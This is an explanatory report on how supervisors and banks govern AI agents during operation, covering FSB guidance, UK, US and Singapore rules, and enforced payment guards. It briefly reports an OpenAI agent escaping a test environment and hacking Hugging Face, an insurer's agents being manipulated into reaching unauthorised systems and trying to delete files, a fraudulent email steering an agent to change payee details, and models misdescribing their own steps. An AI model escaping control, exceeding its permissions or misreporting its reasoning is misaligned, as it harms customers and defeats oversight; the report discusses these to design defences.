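# Runtime governance of AI agents in financial services: what supervisors expect and which controls work at machine speed

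## AI agents in financial firms and the case for control during operation

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out in several steps by calling other programs. Banks, insurers and investment firms use agents to write code, draft documents, answer customers and look for fraud. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent with the right permissions can alter a customer's record, send a message or move money. Runtime governance means monitoring an agent and enforcing the firm's policy on its actions while it runs, as distinct from reviewing it before deployment or afterwards.

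### The parts of an agent

The language model is only one component of an AI agent. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model combined with instructions, tools, memory and guardrails. The instructions, or system prompt, are standing text that sets out the agent's role. The tools are databases, file systems and outside services. Memory consists of stored documents and records of earlier work, and guardrails are policies and checks. Orchestration software connects these parts. It passes text to the model, runs the programs that the model's output calls for, and feeds the results back.

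Suppose a customer types into a bank's app: "Please send my landlord the rent, same as last month." A simple agent might handle the request like this:

1. The orchestration software adds the message to the standing instructions and passes both to the language model.
2. The model produces a request, in a fixed format, for the customer's list of payees. The software runs the query and returns the landlord's name and account number.
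3. The model requests last month's transactions, which include a payment of £1,150 to that account.
4. It requests the current balance, which is £1,900.
5. It produces a payment instruction for £1,150. The software forwards this to the payments system, and the money leaves the account.
6. The model writes a confirmation to the customer, and the software stores a note that this payee is the landlord.

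Each request the agent makes to another program is a tool call. The calls in steps 2 to 4 only read data. The call in step 5 has a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent. Storing the note also has a side effect if other systems rely on it. A run is one execution from start to end. Its path is the recorded sequence of states and actions.

The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into a payment. A bank can therefore stop a bad payment before the software sends it, without having to make the model itself reliable.

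### How many firms use agents, and how freely

The most detailed recent figures come from the United Kingdom. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

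Most of these agents have little freedom. Eighty per cent of firms reported agents that support human decisions, 46% reported agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% reported agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only two of the 105 firms (2%) reported agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

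Productivity tools and coding assistants were the most common types. About 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within the year, so the rent-paying agent described above is still unusual. However, Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) mentions several pilots of agent-led payments among applications to the FCA's testing schemes. Among the largest trading firms, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story.

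The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes how a large international bank benefited from an AI agent while keeping people in charge. The bank built the agent to look for new fraud patterns and propose rules to catch them, and its fraud analysts review every proposed rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. According to the draft, it helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period in 2025. The bank's other fraud controls were also operating, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the agent.

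Adoption looks lower worldwide. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 352 financial firms. It put "active adoption" of agents at 52%, according to a June 2026 Reuters story on CNA, the Singapore news site. That figure includes the 29% of firms that were piloting agents as well as the 23% that had gone further. Fintech companies were ahead of traditional institutions, at 57% against 45%.

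Both surveys cover only firms that chose to take part, a limit Legal 500 points out for the UK results. The UK firms also reported on themselves, and the results count a small firm with one coding assistant the same as a large bank with hundreds of systems, although the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In the Cambridge sample, 37% of firms had 50 employees or fewer, and the data date from October 2025 to January 2026, which is old for this technology.

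CIO Dive, a trade news site, reports on a June 2026 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The gap between 93% and 2% is probably due more to different definitions of autonomy than to different samples. A loose definition would include agents that execute actions within predefined rules, which 46% of the UK firms had. The safest reading is that agents are common, many can already act within limits, and very few can act freely.

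### How banks control an ordinary model

Banks have long managed the risk that their models are wrong by listing the models they use, validating them, monitoring them and challenging their results. This practice, called model risk management, usually divides the work among three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit that uses a model and is accountable for the outcome. The second is an independent risk function, which tests the model, questions its assumptions and can withhold approval. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the business unit and the risk function have followed the bank's policy.

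The Financial Stability Board notes that several banks use machine-learning models to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. The lending team trains such a credit-scoring model on past loans and documents how it works. Validators then test the model on loans not used in training, checking whether applicants with poor scores defaulted more often and whether predicted default rates match actual ones. If satisfied, they approve the model for a stated use. The bank then repeats these checks periodically on batches of new loans, and the validators review the model again on a schedule or when its results worsen.

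This works because a credit model gives the same application the same score until somebody changes the model. The score also does nothing by itself, since a separate lending process grants or refuses the loan. One bad loan among 100,000 is an expected cost of lending, and errors in the model tend to show up in averages. A model that scores applicants somewhat too high costs the lender money over months, and the lender can correct it before the losses become serious.

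### Why periodic validation fits agents badly

Szpruch and colleagues trace this pattern of validation and scheduled review to US guidance from 2011, which US regulators have since revised, and UK guidance from 2023. Their main objection to it is that an agent reaches its result through a sequence of actions, and many serious failures are failures of process, such as a skipped approval or unsafe tool use.

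In the rent example, an email in the customer's file might give new bank details for the landlord, and the agent might update the payee record before paying. The agent is permitted to read the file, update a payee and make a payment, but taking those steps in that order, based on an unverified email, amounts to a familiar kind of fraud. The confirmation to the customer could be identical to the one sent after a sound run. A validator who compares requests with replies, as one compares applications with scores, would find nothing wrong.

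Firms cannot test every path an agent might take before it operates. An agent that chooses among ten tool calls at each of eight steps has 100 million possible sequences. Testing them at one per second would take more than three years, even without varying the amount, payee or wording. Szpruch and colleagues note that small changes in phrasing can send an agent down a materially different path. Testing a sample that concentrates on dangerous paths is well worth doing, but it will always cover only a small fraction of the possibilities.

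Average accuracy is also less useful. An agent that handles 100,000 transfers a month and gets 99.9% of them right still gets 100 wrong. The average does not show whether those were all £20 errors or included a £200,000 payment to a criminal, and the money will be gone by the next scheduled review.

An AI system may also change after approval. Members of the AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank of England runs with industry, discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often arrive at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Even with the same model, a new tool or prompt can change an agent's abilities, according to the Financial Stability Board's final guidance of October 2026, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The UK survey suggests that many firms are poorly placed to notice such changes.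 Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, and for such systems 81% of respondents relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. While 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring. The FCA also found firms that had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

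Practitioners have reached a similar view. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from banks and insurers, meeting in late 2025, said traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as agents spread. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the whole system. Firms have an interest in lighter validation, so their complaint should be treated with some caution. But they objected to the method of validation rather than to the UK's model risk rules, which participants praised as pragmatic. Most also saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI.

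Testing before launch is still useful. Szpruch and colleagues keep it but apply it to capabilities, which are bounded classes of action, each with its own permissions, constraints and required evidence. A bank could validate "look up a payee" once and reuse the evidence for every agent that does it. When an agent combines capabilities, its behaviour still needs to be controlled during operation.

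### Instructions and enforced limits

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than £1,000 without asking the customer to confirm." The rule applies to the £1,150 rent payment, and a good model will usually follow it. But the model receives the rule as text, alongside the customer's message and whatever the tools return. The rule makes the right output more likely, but it doesn't block the payment if the model fails to ask.

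The bank could instead enforce the limit outside the model. Software in front of the payments system would reject any payment above £1,000 that lacks a confirmation code, and only the customer's app could issue the code. If the model wrongly instructed such a payment, no money would move without the code. A condition like this on the next step is called a guard, and the separate program that evaluates guards and allows, blocks or escalates an action is called a policy engine.

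Szpruch and colleagues call prompt-level guardrails "advisory" and say that relying on them gives an illusion of control. This is harsh, since a good instruction does reduce the number of bad attempts, but they are right that a bank cannot promise its supervisor control on the strength of a prompt. The Financial Stability Board warns in its final guidance, quoted in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The same risk applies to instructions in a prompt, because the agent has to interpret them.

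An enforced limit can also fail if its builders leave a way around it. According to the same CNA story, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The builders of the payment guard would make an equivalent mistake if they left a second route to the payments system that bypasses the policy engine.

### Deterministic and model-based checks

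Moving a check outside the agent's own model does not by itself make the check reliable. A deterministic check applies fixed rules or arithmetic and always gives the same result for the same input. It can test whether £1,150 is less than the balance, or whether the account number matches the one on the bank's register. A model-based check uses a language model or other statistical model to judge the output or action. It might assess whether a customer's message shows signs of pressure from a fraudster, or whether a draft reply is misleading.

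Many firms use a second language model to check the first. Szpruch and colleagues object that such a checker assesses whether an answer looks reasonable in context, and the first model is already good at producing answers that do, so a fluent answer with a wrong number can get past both. They add that model-based judges do not enforce numerical constraints and can miss the difference between a statement and its negation. For a capital ratio or a payment limit, where an answer is either right or wrong, they want a deterministic check to make the binding decision in bounded time and independently of the language model. Model-based checks may provide useful signals, but the bank should treat them as non-binding and account for the remaining risk.

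The argument is convincing for numbers and permissions, but it leaves much uncovered. Nobody can write a fixed rule for every sign of fraud or every misleading sentence, and a deterministic check on bad data gives the same wrong answer every time. A deterministic check can also depend on a statistical model. Szpruch and colleagues propose, among other conditions, a minimum score for how well the current task agrees with verified knowledge. Comparing a score of 0.82 with a threshold of 0.80 is deterministic, but if a statistical model produced the score, the decision is only as reliable as that model, and the bank has to validate and monitor it like any other.

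## What the Financial Stability Board recommends for AI agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies. It does not supervise firms, and its decisions are not legally binding. It published draft guidance on AI on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Both versions contain 12 "sound practices". Four cover how a firm governs AI overall, and eight cover how it manages each use of AI, including testing, human oversight, security and suppliers.

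### A voluntary menu

In the draft, the Financial Stability Board describes the 12 practices as a menu and says it does not intend to set an international standard. A large bank that runs agents in a critical function may need most of them, while a small insurer with one agent that sorts documents may need only a few. A firm that adopts all 12 must still obey local law. The final version is also a menu and not an international standard, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

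The FSB's guidance is voluntary, but it can still carry weight because supervisors helped to write it. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises that country's banks, led the work, according to the FSB's press release on the draft (2026). In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden predicts that the practices will influence supervision and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. Law firms earn fees from such comparisons, but the prediction is plausible.

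The practices also have a limited scope because the FSB did not develop them to address risks from frontier models (the most capable ones), as the law firm Orrick (2026) points out. Some of the practices would still help with those risks. The draft appeared amid growing concern about the cyber security implications of advanced AI, prompted partly by Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos system, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*.

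### Six forms of human oversight

Sound Practice 10 is the most directly relevant to agents in operation. It recommends human oversight suited to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. Materiality is the importance of the use to the firm's survival, critical operations and legal duties, while risk is the harm the use could cause. A use can have low materiality but high risk. The Financial Stability Board's example is an agent that performs a minor task but has access to a large amount of sensitive data. Explainability is how far people can understand how the system gets from inputs to outputs.

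The draft sets a fairly demanding standard for oversight. The people responsible need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and the draft lists the belief that human involvement guarantees effective oversight among common misconceptions. It then describes six forms, which would apply to the rent-paying agent roughly as follows:

- Human-in-the-loop means that a person approves every decision. The FSB suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. The rent payment would wait for a person.
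- AI-in-the-loop means that software watches the agent and alerts people, who decide what to do. An alert might follow an unusual run of payments.
- Human-on-the-loop means that people step in periodically or when necessary. The agent would handle routine requests and pass the customer to an employee when, for example, its confidence was low.
- Human-in-command means that people decide how much autonomy the agent has and set its guardrails. The FSB aims this form at highly autonomous systems such as agents. Managers might allow payments to existing payees only.
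- A kill switch lets people halt or restrict the agent. It can shut the agent down completely, as firms can do with trading algorithms, or hand its work back to people in stages.
- Contestability gives customers a way to appeal and obtain redress. The customer could dispute a payment that went to the wrong account.

These forms of oversight act at different times. If the £1,150 leaves the account within a second, only prior approval or a limit set in advance can prevent the loss. Alerts and kill switches mostly help stop further bad payments, and an appeal may recover the money later. A firm could truthfully report that it has human oversight of an agent even if nobody sees the agent's payments before they go out. A supervisor needs to ask which form the firm uses for which actions.

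The FSB includes AI-in-the-loop in its draft because it considers real-time human monitoring impractical as the use of agents grows, and a single agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. Securities regulators are exploring a similar idea. Their international body, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), finalised a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets on 25 May 2026. Some member authorities are experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another, according to the toolkit as described in The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

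A regulator's experiment with a method is not evidence that the method works. This kind of judge is a model-based check, so it is more useful for raising alerts than as the only control that can stop a payment. Under the draft, the firm and its staff remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

### Measures for agents

The draft also lists steps specific to generative AI and agents. The Financial Stability Board presents them as things that firms do, so these too are options rather than requirements.

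Several of the steps cover how a firm identifies its agents and limits what they can do. The firm gives each agent its own documented identifier, so that staff can tell which agent took an action. It defines which actions are prohibited and which need approval, such as high-risk actions or those outside the agent's original scope. It can also limit the agent's contact with outside programs, data and other agents until it is confident the agent can handle them safely. Sound Practice 11, on cyber security, adds the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. If the rent agent could read the list of payees but not change it, a fraudulent email with new bank details could not lead it to alter the landlord's record.

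Some large banks already keep this information in their inventories of AI systems. For each agent, they record the tools it can use, its components and its guardrails. The more mature banks "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and then deploy it in several places. This resembles the reusable capabilities that Szpruch and colleagues propose, except that the bank approves a whole agent rather than a class of action. Such a certificate is easier to administer, but it goes out of date whenever the agent gets a new tool.

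The strictest measures apply to agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money. Transactions above a certain value can require approval by a person or by two parties (dual authorisation). Firms can also keep an audit trail of every transaction and restrict agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment. With that restriction, the rent agent could prepare the payment but not send it.

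The draft leaves open whether the customer can be the person who executes the payment. If a tap in the customer's app is enough, a bank can offer the service to millions of people, but the service is hardly worth building if a bank employee has to execute each payment.

The FSB's draft also recommends that firms investigate when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which it calls rubber-stamping, or override them so often that the agent seems badly misaligned with what the firm wants. A 100% approval rate is ambiguous, since the agent may be good at its job. A firm could test its reviewers by adding deliberately flawed proposals to the queue and counting how many they catch. Separately, reviewers may not be able to keep pace with an agent.

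For monitoring, the draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used, and the outcome, including what the agent treated as success. It singles out tool use that goes beyond the task, such as reading more customer records than necessary. The record of tool calls deserves more trust than the record of reasoning. In one of the draft's examples, an insurer takes account of research showing that a language model may describe one set of steps while using another.

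The firms in the draft's examples are starting to use agents cautiously. One firm bars its agent from all financial transactions until the firm has done more testing, and its validators try to talk the agent into exceeding its limits. Once the agent is running, staff review a sample of its activity. Sampling is reasonable for simple internal tasks but would be weak protection for payments. If one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 random runs has only about a 5% chance of seeing a bad one.

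Trying to break an agent before launch can reveal more. In a case study in the final report, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, according to DIGIT. One agent tried to delete data files. This is why a firm should not rely on an agent's good behaviour to keep it out of other systems. An attacker gains very little by persuading an agent to delete files if it has no permission to do so. DIGIT gives no success rate for the attacks and no details of the agents' permissions, so the case doesn't show how common the problem is.

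### What changed between June and October

The final version is firmer about agents. According to CNA, the FSB attributed this to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

The most practical change is that the final version recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, whereas the draft suggested approval "at appropriate checkpoints". A bank might require approval for a new payee, a payment above £1,000 or a recent change to a payee's bank details. Its engineers can then turn these conditions into guards that a policy engine enforces. As CNA summarises it, the recommendation would also allow a weaker design, in which the bank only adds the triggers to the agent's instructions.

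The FSB now also describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. The emphasis has changed more than the method. *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report from InfoCom, explains that the intensity of oversight still depends on materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, which are the five factors in the draft.

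Finally, the FSB dropped its draft advice that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The final version warns instead that agents do not reason like humans, PYMNTS reports. The change is sensible, because a firm can't count on an agent to have an employee's common sense or fear of losing a job. A manager can tell a new employee to "sort out the landlord's payment" and expect them to know that this doesn't include changing bank details on the strength of an email. Some controls designed for staff, such as individual identifiers, limited permissions and dual authorisation, still work well for agents because they don't depend on the good sense of whoever requests the payment.

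### The industry's objection

The main trade associations for large banks and securities firms in Europe, Asia and North America responded to the draft through their joint body, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA). In its letter of 21 July, GFMA (2026) broadly supported the practices but worried about how supervisors would use them. It asked the FSB to present case studies as illustrations rather than preferred models, and to treat particular documents, inventory tools and cyber security frameworks as examples. Otherwise, a bank might have to explain to its supervisor why it did not copy a method that suited another bank.

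GFMA also objected to any wording that might require human oversight in all circumstances. It argued that for lower-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent testing may work better than manual reviews that add nothing. Banks would save money if supervisors accepted this argument, but it is sound for low-risk work. A person who approves thousands of harmless database queries will probably pay less attention to a harmful one. The FSB's own doubts about real-time human monitoring also support GFMA's argument.

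GFMA's request that firms be able to rely on existing frameworks, including model risk management, is less convincing for agents. These frameworks can assign responsibility and set standards of evidence, but unless a firm extends them, they will not stop an unsafe sequence of actions while an agent is running. GFMA itself lists autonomous action and the difficulty of real-time human oversight among the distinct risks of newer forms of AI.

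GFMA also points out in the letter that major AI providers often supply their own guardrails, audit logs and control interfaces, which do not carry over from one provider to another. A bank that uses three providers may have to build its monitoring three times. GFMA asked the FSB to encourage work on common interfaces and to coordinate with IOSCO, which plans to examine how firms govern, disclose and keep records of their use of AI in capital markets.

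The final version partly accommodates the associations, but only by keeping what the draft already offered. The practices remain voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk, DIGIT reports. Oversight still varies with the use. On high-risk agents, the FSB moved towards more specific controls. A bank can still argue that an agent which summarises internal documents needs no human approval, but this will be harder to argue for an agent that moves customers' money.

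### Which recommendations a supervisor could test

A control is testable if an outsider can try to break it and see whether it holds. Many of the FSB's measures for agents are testable once the firm has filled in the details. The table lists an illustrative check for each one, but these checks are not part of the FSB's guidance.

| Recommendation | A possible check | What the firm still decides |
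|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers (draft) | Match every logged tool call to an agent in the inventory | Whether copies and sub-agents get their own identifiers |
| Prohibited actions (draft) | Attempt each action and confirm that the system refuses it | Which actions to prohibit |
| Approval or dual authorisation above a value (draft) | Submit a larger payment without approval | The value, who approves, and whether small payments add up towards the limit |
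| Restricted access to payment systems (draft) | Try to pay using the agent's own credentials | Any exceptions, and who executes payments |
| Audit trails (draft) | Pick a payment and reconstruct the run behind it | How much to record and how long to keep it |
| Kill switch (draft) | Stop the agent in a drill and time it | Who may use the switch, and when |
| Checks for rubber-stamping (draft) | Compare approval rates and insert flawed proposals | What pattern counts as suspicious |
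| Risk-based approval triggers (final) | Submit cases just inside and just outside each trigger | The triggers themselves |
| More intensive oversight of higher-risk uses (final) | Compare the firm's practice with its own policy | Which uses are higher-risk, and what "more intensive" means |

A firm can pass most of these checks with badly chosen limits. The Financial Stability Board's draft doesn't specify above what value a payment needs approval. A bank that set the threshold at £1 million could show its supervisor a working control while its agent repeatedly sent £1,150 payments to fraudsters. A limit of £1,000 per payment would not help much either if the agent could split £1,150 into two payments of £575.

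The draft leaves such choices to the firm, within limits that its board and senior management set when they decide how much risk to accept. They might, for example, prohibit fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business. A supervisor can enforce these limits even without a common standard, by asking the board to justify them and then testing whether the agent stays within them.

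## What national supervisors and existing law require

Unlike the Financial Stability Board, national supervisors can fine a firm, restrict its business or bar its managers, but they generally need to show that the firm broke a law or a binding rule. They also publish guidance on how they expect firms to behave. A firm that departs from guidance has not broken the law, though it may have to explain itself. Almost everything that US, UK, Singaporean and EU financial authorities have written specifically about AI agents is guidance. The binding rules are mostly older, and they cover agents because they apply to whatever staff or software a firm uses.

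### The United States leaves agents out of its model guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how US banks should manage their models. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

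In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." They say a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for any tool it does not cover.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to data to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules. In a US version of the rent-paying agent, the language model that plans the payment and the program that rejects payments above a limit are both out of scope. If the agent also consults a conventional statistical model that scores payments for fraud, that model is still in scope, and the bank could comply with SR 26-2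 while validating only that model.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. "Unsafe or unsound practices" is a long-standing legal standard in US banking that gives supervisors wide discretion.

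The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. In May, the consultancy Protiviti (2026) still described it as forthcoming, and it is unclear whether the agencies have published it since. The agencies would use the request only to collect information, so they would still have to propose and then finalize any new guidance before banks could follow it.

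### Whether the US exclusion leaves a gap

Protiviti describes the exclusion as a gap that regulators have acknowledged by promising to ask for information. An American Banker article argues that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agents on their own. Another American Banker article takes the opposite view, arguing that the footnote does not relieve banks of their obligations because existing risk management expectations still apply and other regulations on what banks do with AI outputs have not changed.

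Suppose a fraudulent email leads a US bank's agent to change a payee's details and then pay the fraudster. If the bank let the agent do both without any check, supervisors could call that an unsafe practice, even if no guidance mentioned agents. The footnote would not be a defense, because the bank's general duties make it responsible for what the agent does.

They are much less useful to a bank deciding what to build. Its engineers need to know whether to block a suspicious payment or only flag it, how long to keep the record of an agent's run, and whether supervisors will accept one language model as a check on another. They can't work out any of this from a duty to avoid unsafe practices. Examiners have no shared standard for agents either, so they could judge the same weakness differently at two banks.

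But SR 11-7 did not answer these questions. The agencies wrote it for statistical models, and Protiviti sees limits in both the old and the new guidance because agents pose risks beyond traditional model risk. By excluding agents, the agencies removed a standard that fitted agents badly, but they did not remove any control that operated during a run. The main loss is probably inside banks, where a validator who wanted to delay a risky agent could once cite a supervisory document that arguably covered it, but can now cite only the bank's own policy.

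Banks therefore remain responsible for managing the risks of agents, but the exclusion leaves a gap in the methods for doing so. They can fill some of that gap by voluntarily borrowing from SR 26-2. For example, the agencies say that a bank that has to use a model before validation is complete should consider telling the people affected about the model's limitations, restricting its use and monitoring it more closely. Validation of an agent is never complete, because no bank can test every path it might take. The agencies also recommend assessing the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share data, which is good advice for a bank with several agents.

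### UK duties on firms and their managers

The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing frameworks. The two that matter most for agents are both binding.

The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm's business. The regulator can act against a manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including by avoiding causing foreseeable harm. Neither regime changed after the Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026. However, A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* anticipates clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

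Fraudsters have long sent emails with false bank details, so a bank that lets the rent agent update payees from emails can hardly call the resulting loss unforeseeable. Under these duties, the manager responsible would have to explain why nobody had blocked that sequence of actions. The vendor's assurance that the system was safe would be a weak answer, because the FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible whether they built the system or bought it. Many UK firms rely on such assurances for their most important AI systems.

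The FCA expects senior managers to understand AI well enough to oversee and challenge its use, but not to be experts in it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). For an agent, a manager should at least know what it can do without permission and who or what can stop it. Knowing this matters more than being able to explain how a language model works.

Under such broad duties, firms have little way of knowing in advance which controls will be enough. A bank could argue that a payment limit of £100, £1,000 or £10,000 was reasonable, and the FCA would probably judge the choice only after customers had lost money. But broad duties also let firms change their controls as agents improve, without waiting for the FCA to rewrite its rules.

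### The FCA's guidance on agents

The FCA has added some detail in two publications. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI, including 20 short case studies. The examples create no new requirements, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes. The FCA plans to update them as the technology changes.

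For agents, it encourages firms to keep inventories and to set up accountability, escalation routes and compliance controls before deployment, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). It also warns that human review can become a box-ticking exercise and give firms false comfort. If reviewers repeatedly have to protect customers from an agent's mistakes, the firm should consider changing the agent or how it uses it. For instance, a bank whose staff catch ten wrong payees a day should remove the agent's permission to edit payees instead of hiring more reviewers.

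The other publication is the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page from late November that sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an AI system has, the risks it creates, and the controls needed to manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". This is the closest the FCA has come to asking for runtime governance. A firm that reviewed its agent's payments once a week would struggle to show that it was managing the risk in real time.

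The FCA had already said in October that agents need "continuous, conditional assurance", as The Paypers reported. The practical meaning is unclear, but a sensible interpretation is that approval should last only while certain conditions hold. If the vendor replaced the language model or the agent gained a new tool, the firm would have to restrict the agent until someone retested it.

Firms also have to prepare for their customers' agents. The FCA expects a bank to work out how it will recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help. It asks banks to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on. UK payment rules normally require a bank to refund a payment the customer did not authorise. If a customer tells an agent to "pay my rent" and the agent pays a fraudster,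 the bank and the customer may disagree about whether the customer authorised the payment. A record of exactly what the customer approved would help settle the dispute.

More specific standards may follow. The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for "agentic finance" that would cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and execution. It has given no details of how the framework would work. It also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, policymakers and technology providers.

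The Bank of England has publicly gone further. In mid-2026 it raised the possibility of a framework designed for autonomous agents and the need for kill switches to protect markets from system-wide harm, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A senior official said in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons that relying on a person to approve every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". These remarks suggest a move towards automated limits, but they are not yet rules.

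The Bank of England's 2023 supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out principles for managing model risk at UK banks and does not exclude language models. Members of the AI Consortium noted in June 2026 that generative AI systems often end up in the high-risk category under frameworks like this one. Some wanted firms to be able to take account of mitigating factors, such as strong governance and clearly defined boundaries. UK banks may find that model risk management applies almost too heavily to agents, whereas US banks must decide for themselves how far it applies. Neither country's approach specifies how a bank should stop an agent from making a bad tool call.

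### Technology companies that offer agents

Some of the AI agents that make payments for people, such as rent, will belong to technology companies rather than banks. In late November 2026 the FCA warned these companies that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them from financial regulation. Payment services, financial advice, credit broking and financial promotions can require authorisation, and the FCA says it will use its powers against firms that provide regulated services without it.

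The warning coincided with the UK launch of Meta's agent Muse, which can renew car insurance, chase refunds and make online purchases. The UK version, unlike the US one, can't read bank balances or give personalised financial guidance, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). Meta wants to connect Muse to UK banking services, but only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

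The need for authorisation can therefore limit what an agent does even without rules written for agents. This limit is blunt, because authorisation determines which services a company may offer but doesn't govern how its software behaves during a run. General financial information also remains outside regulation. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October that the regulatory boundary may eventually need to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament, Legal 500 reports.

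### Singapore's guidelines are final but not yet in effect

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Unlike the United States, Singapore has written principles broad enough to include agents while the technology is still changing.

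The guidelines take effect in two stages. From 7 October 2027, firms should have oversight by the board and senior management, an inventory of their AI, and a way to assess its risks. By 7 October 2028, they should have controls across the life of each system, such as testing, human oversight, cyber security, monitoring and change management. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. A firm that began deploying agents in 2026 could run them for two years before MAS expected it to have runtime controls.

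Firms will have to consider how much autonomy a system has when they assess its risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* explains that basic policies are enough for uses that could do little harm, such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for stricter controls. Firms remain accountable for AI that others supply, and if they can't reduce its risk to an acceptable level, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

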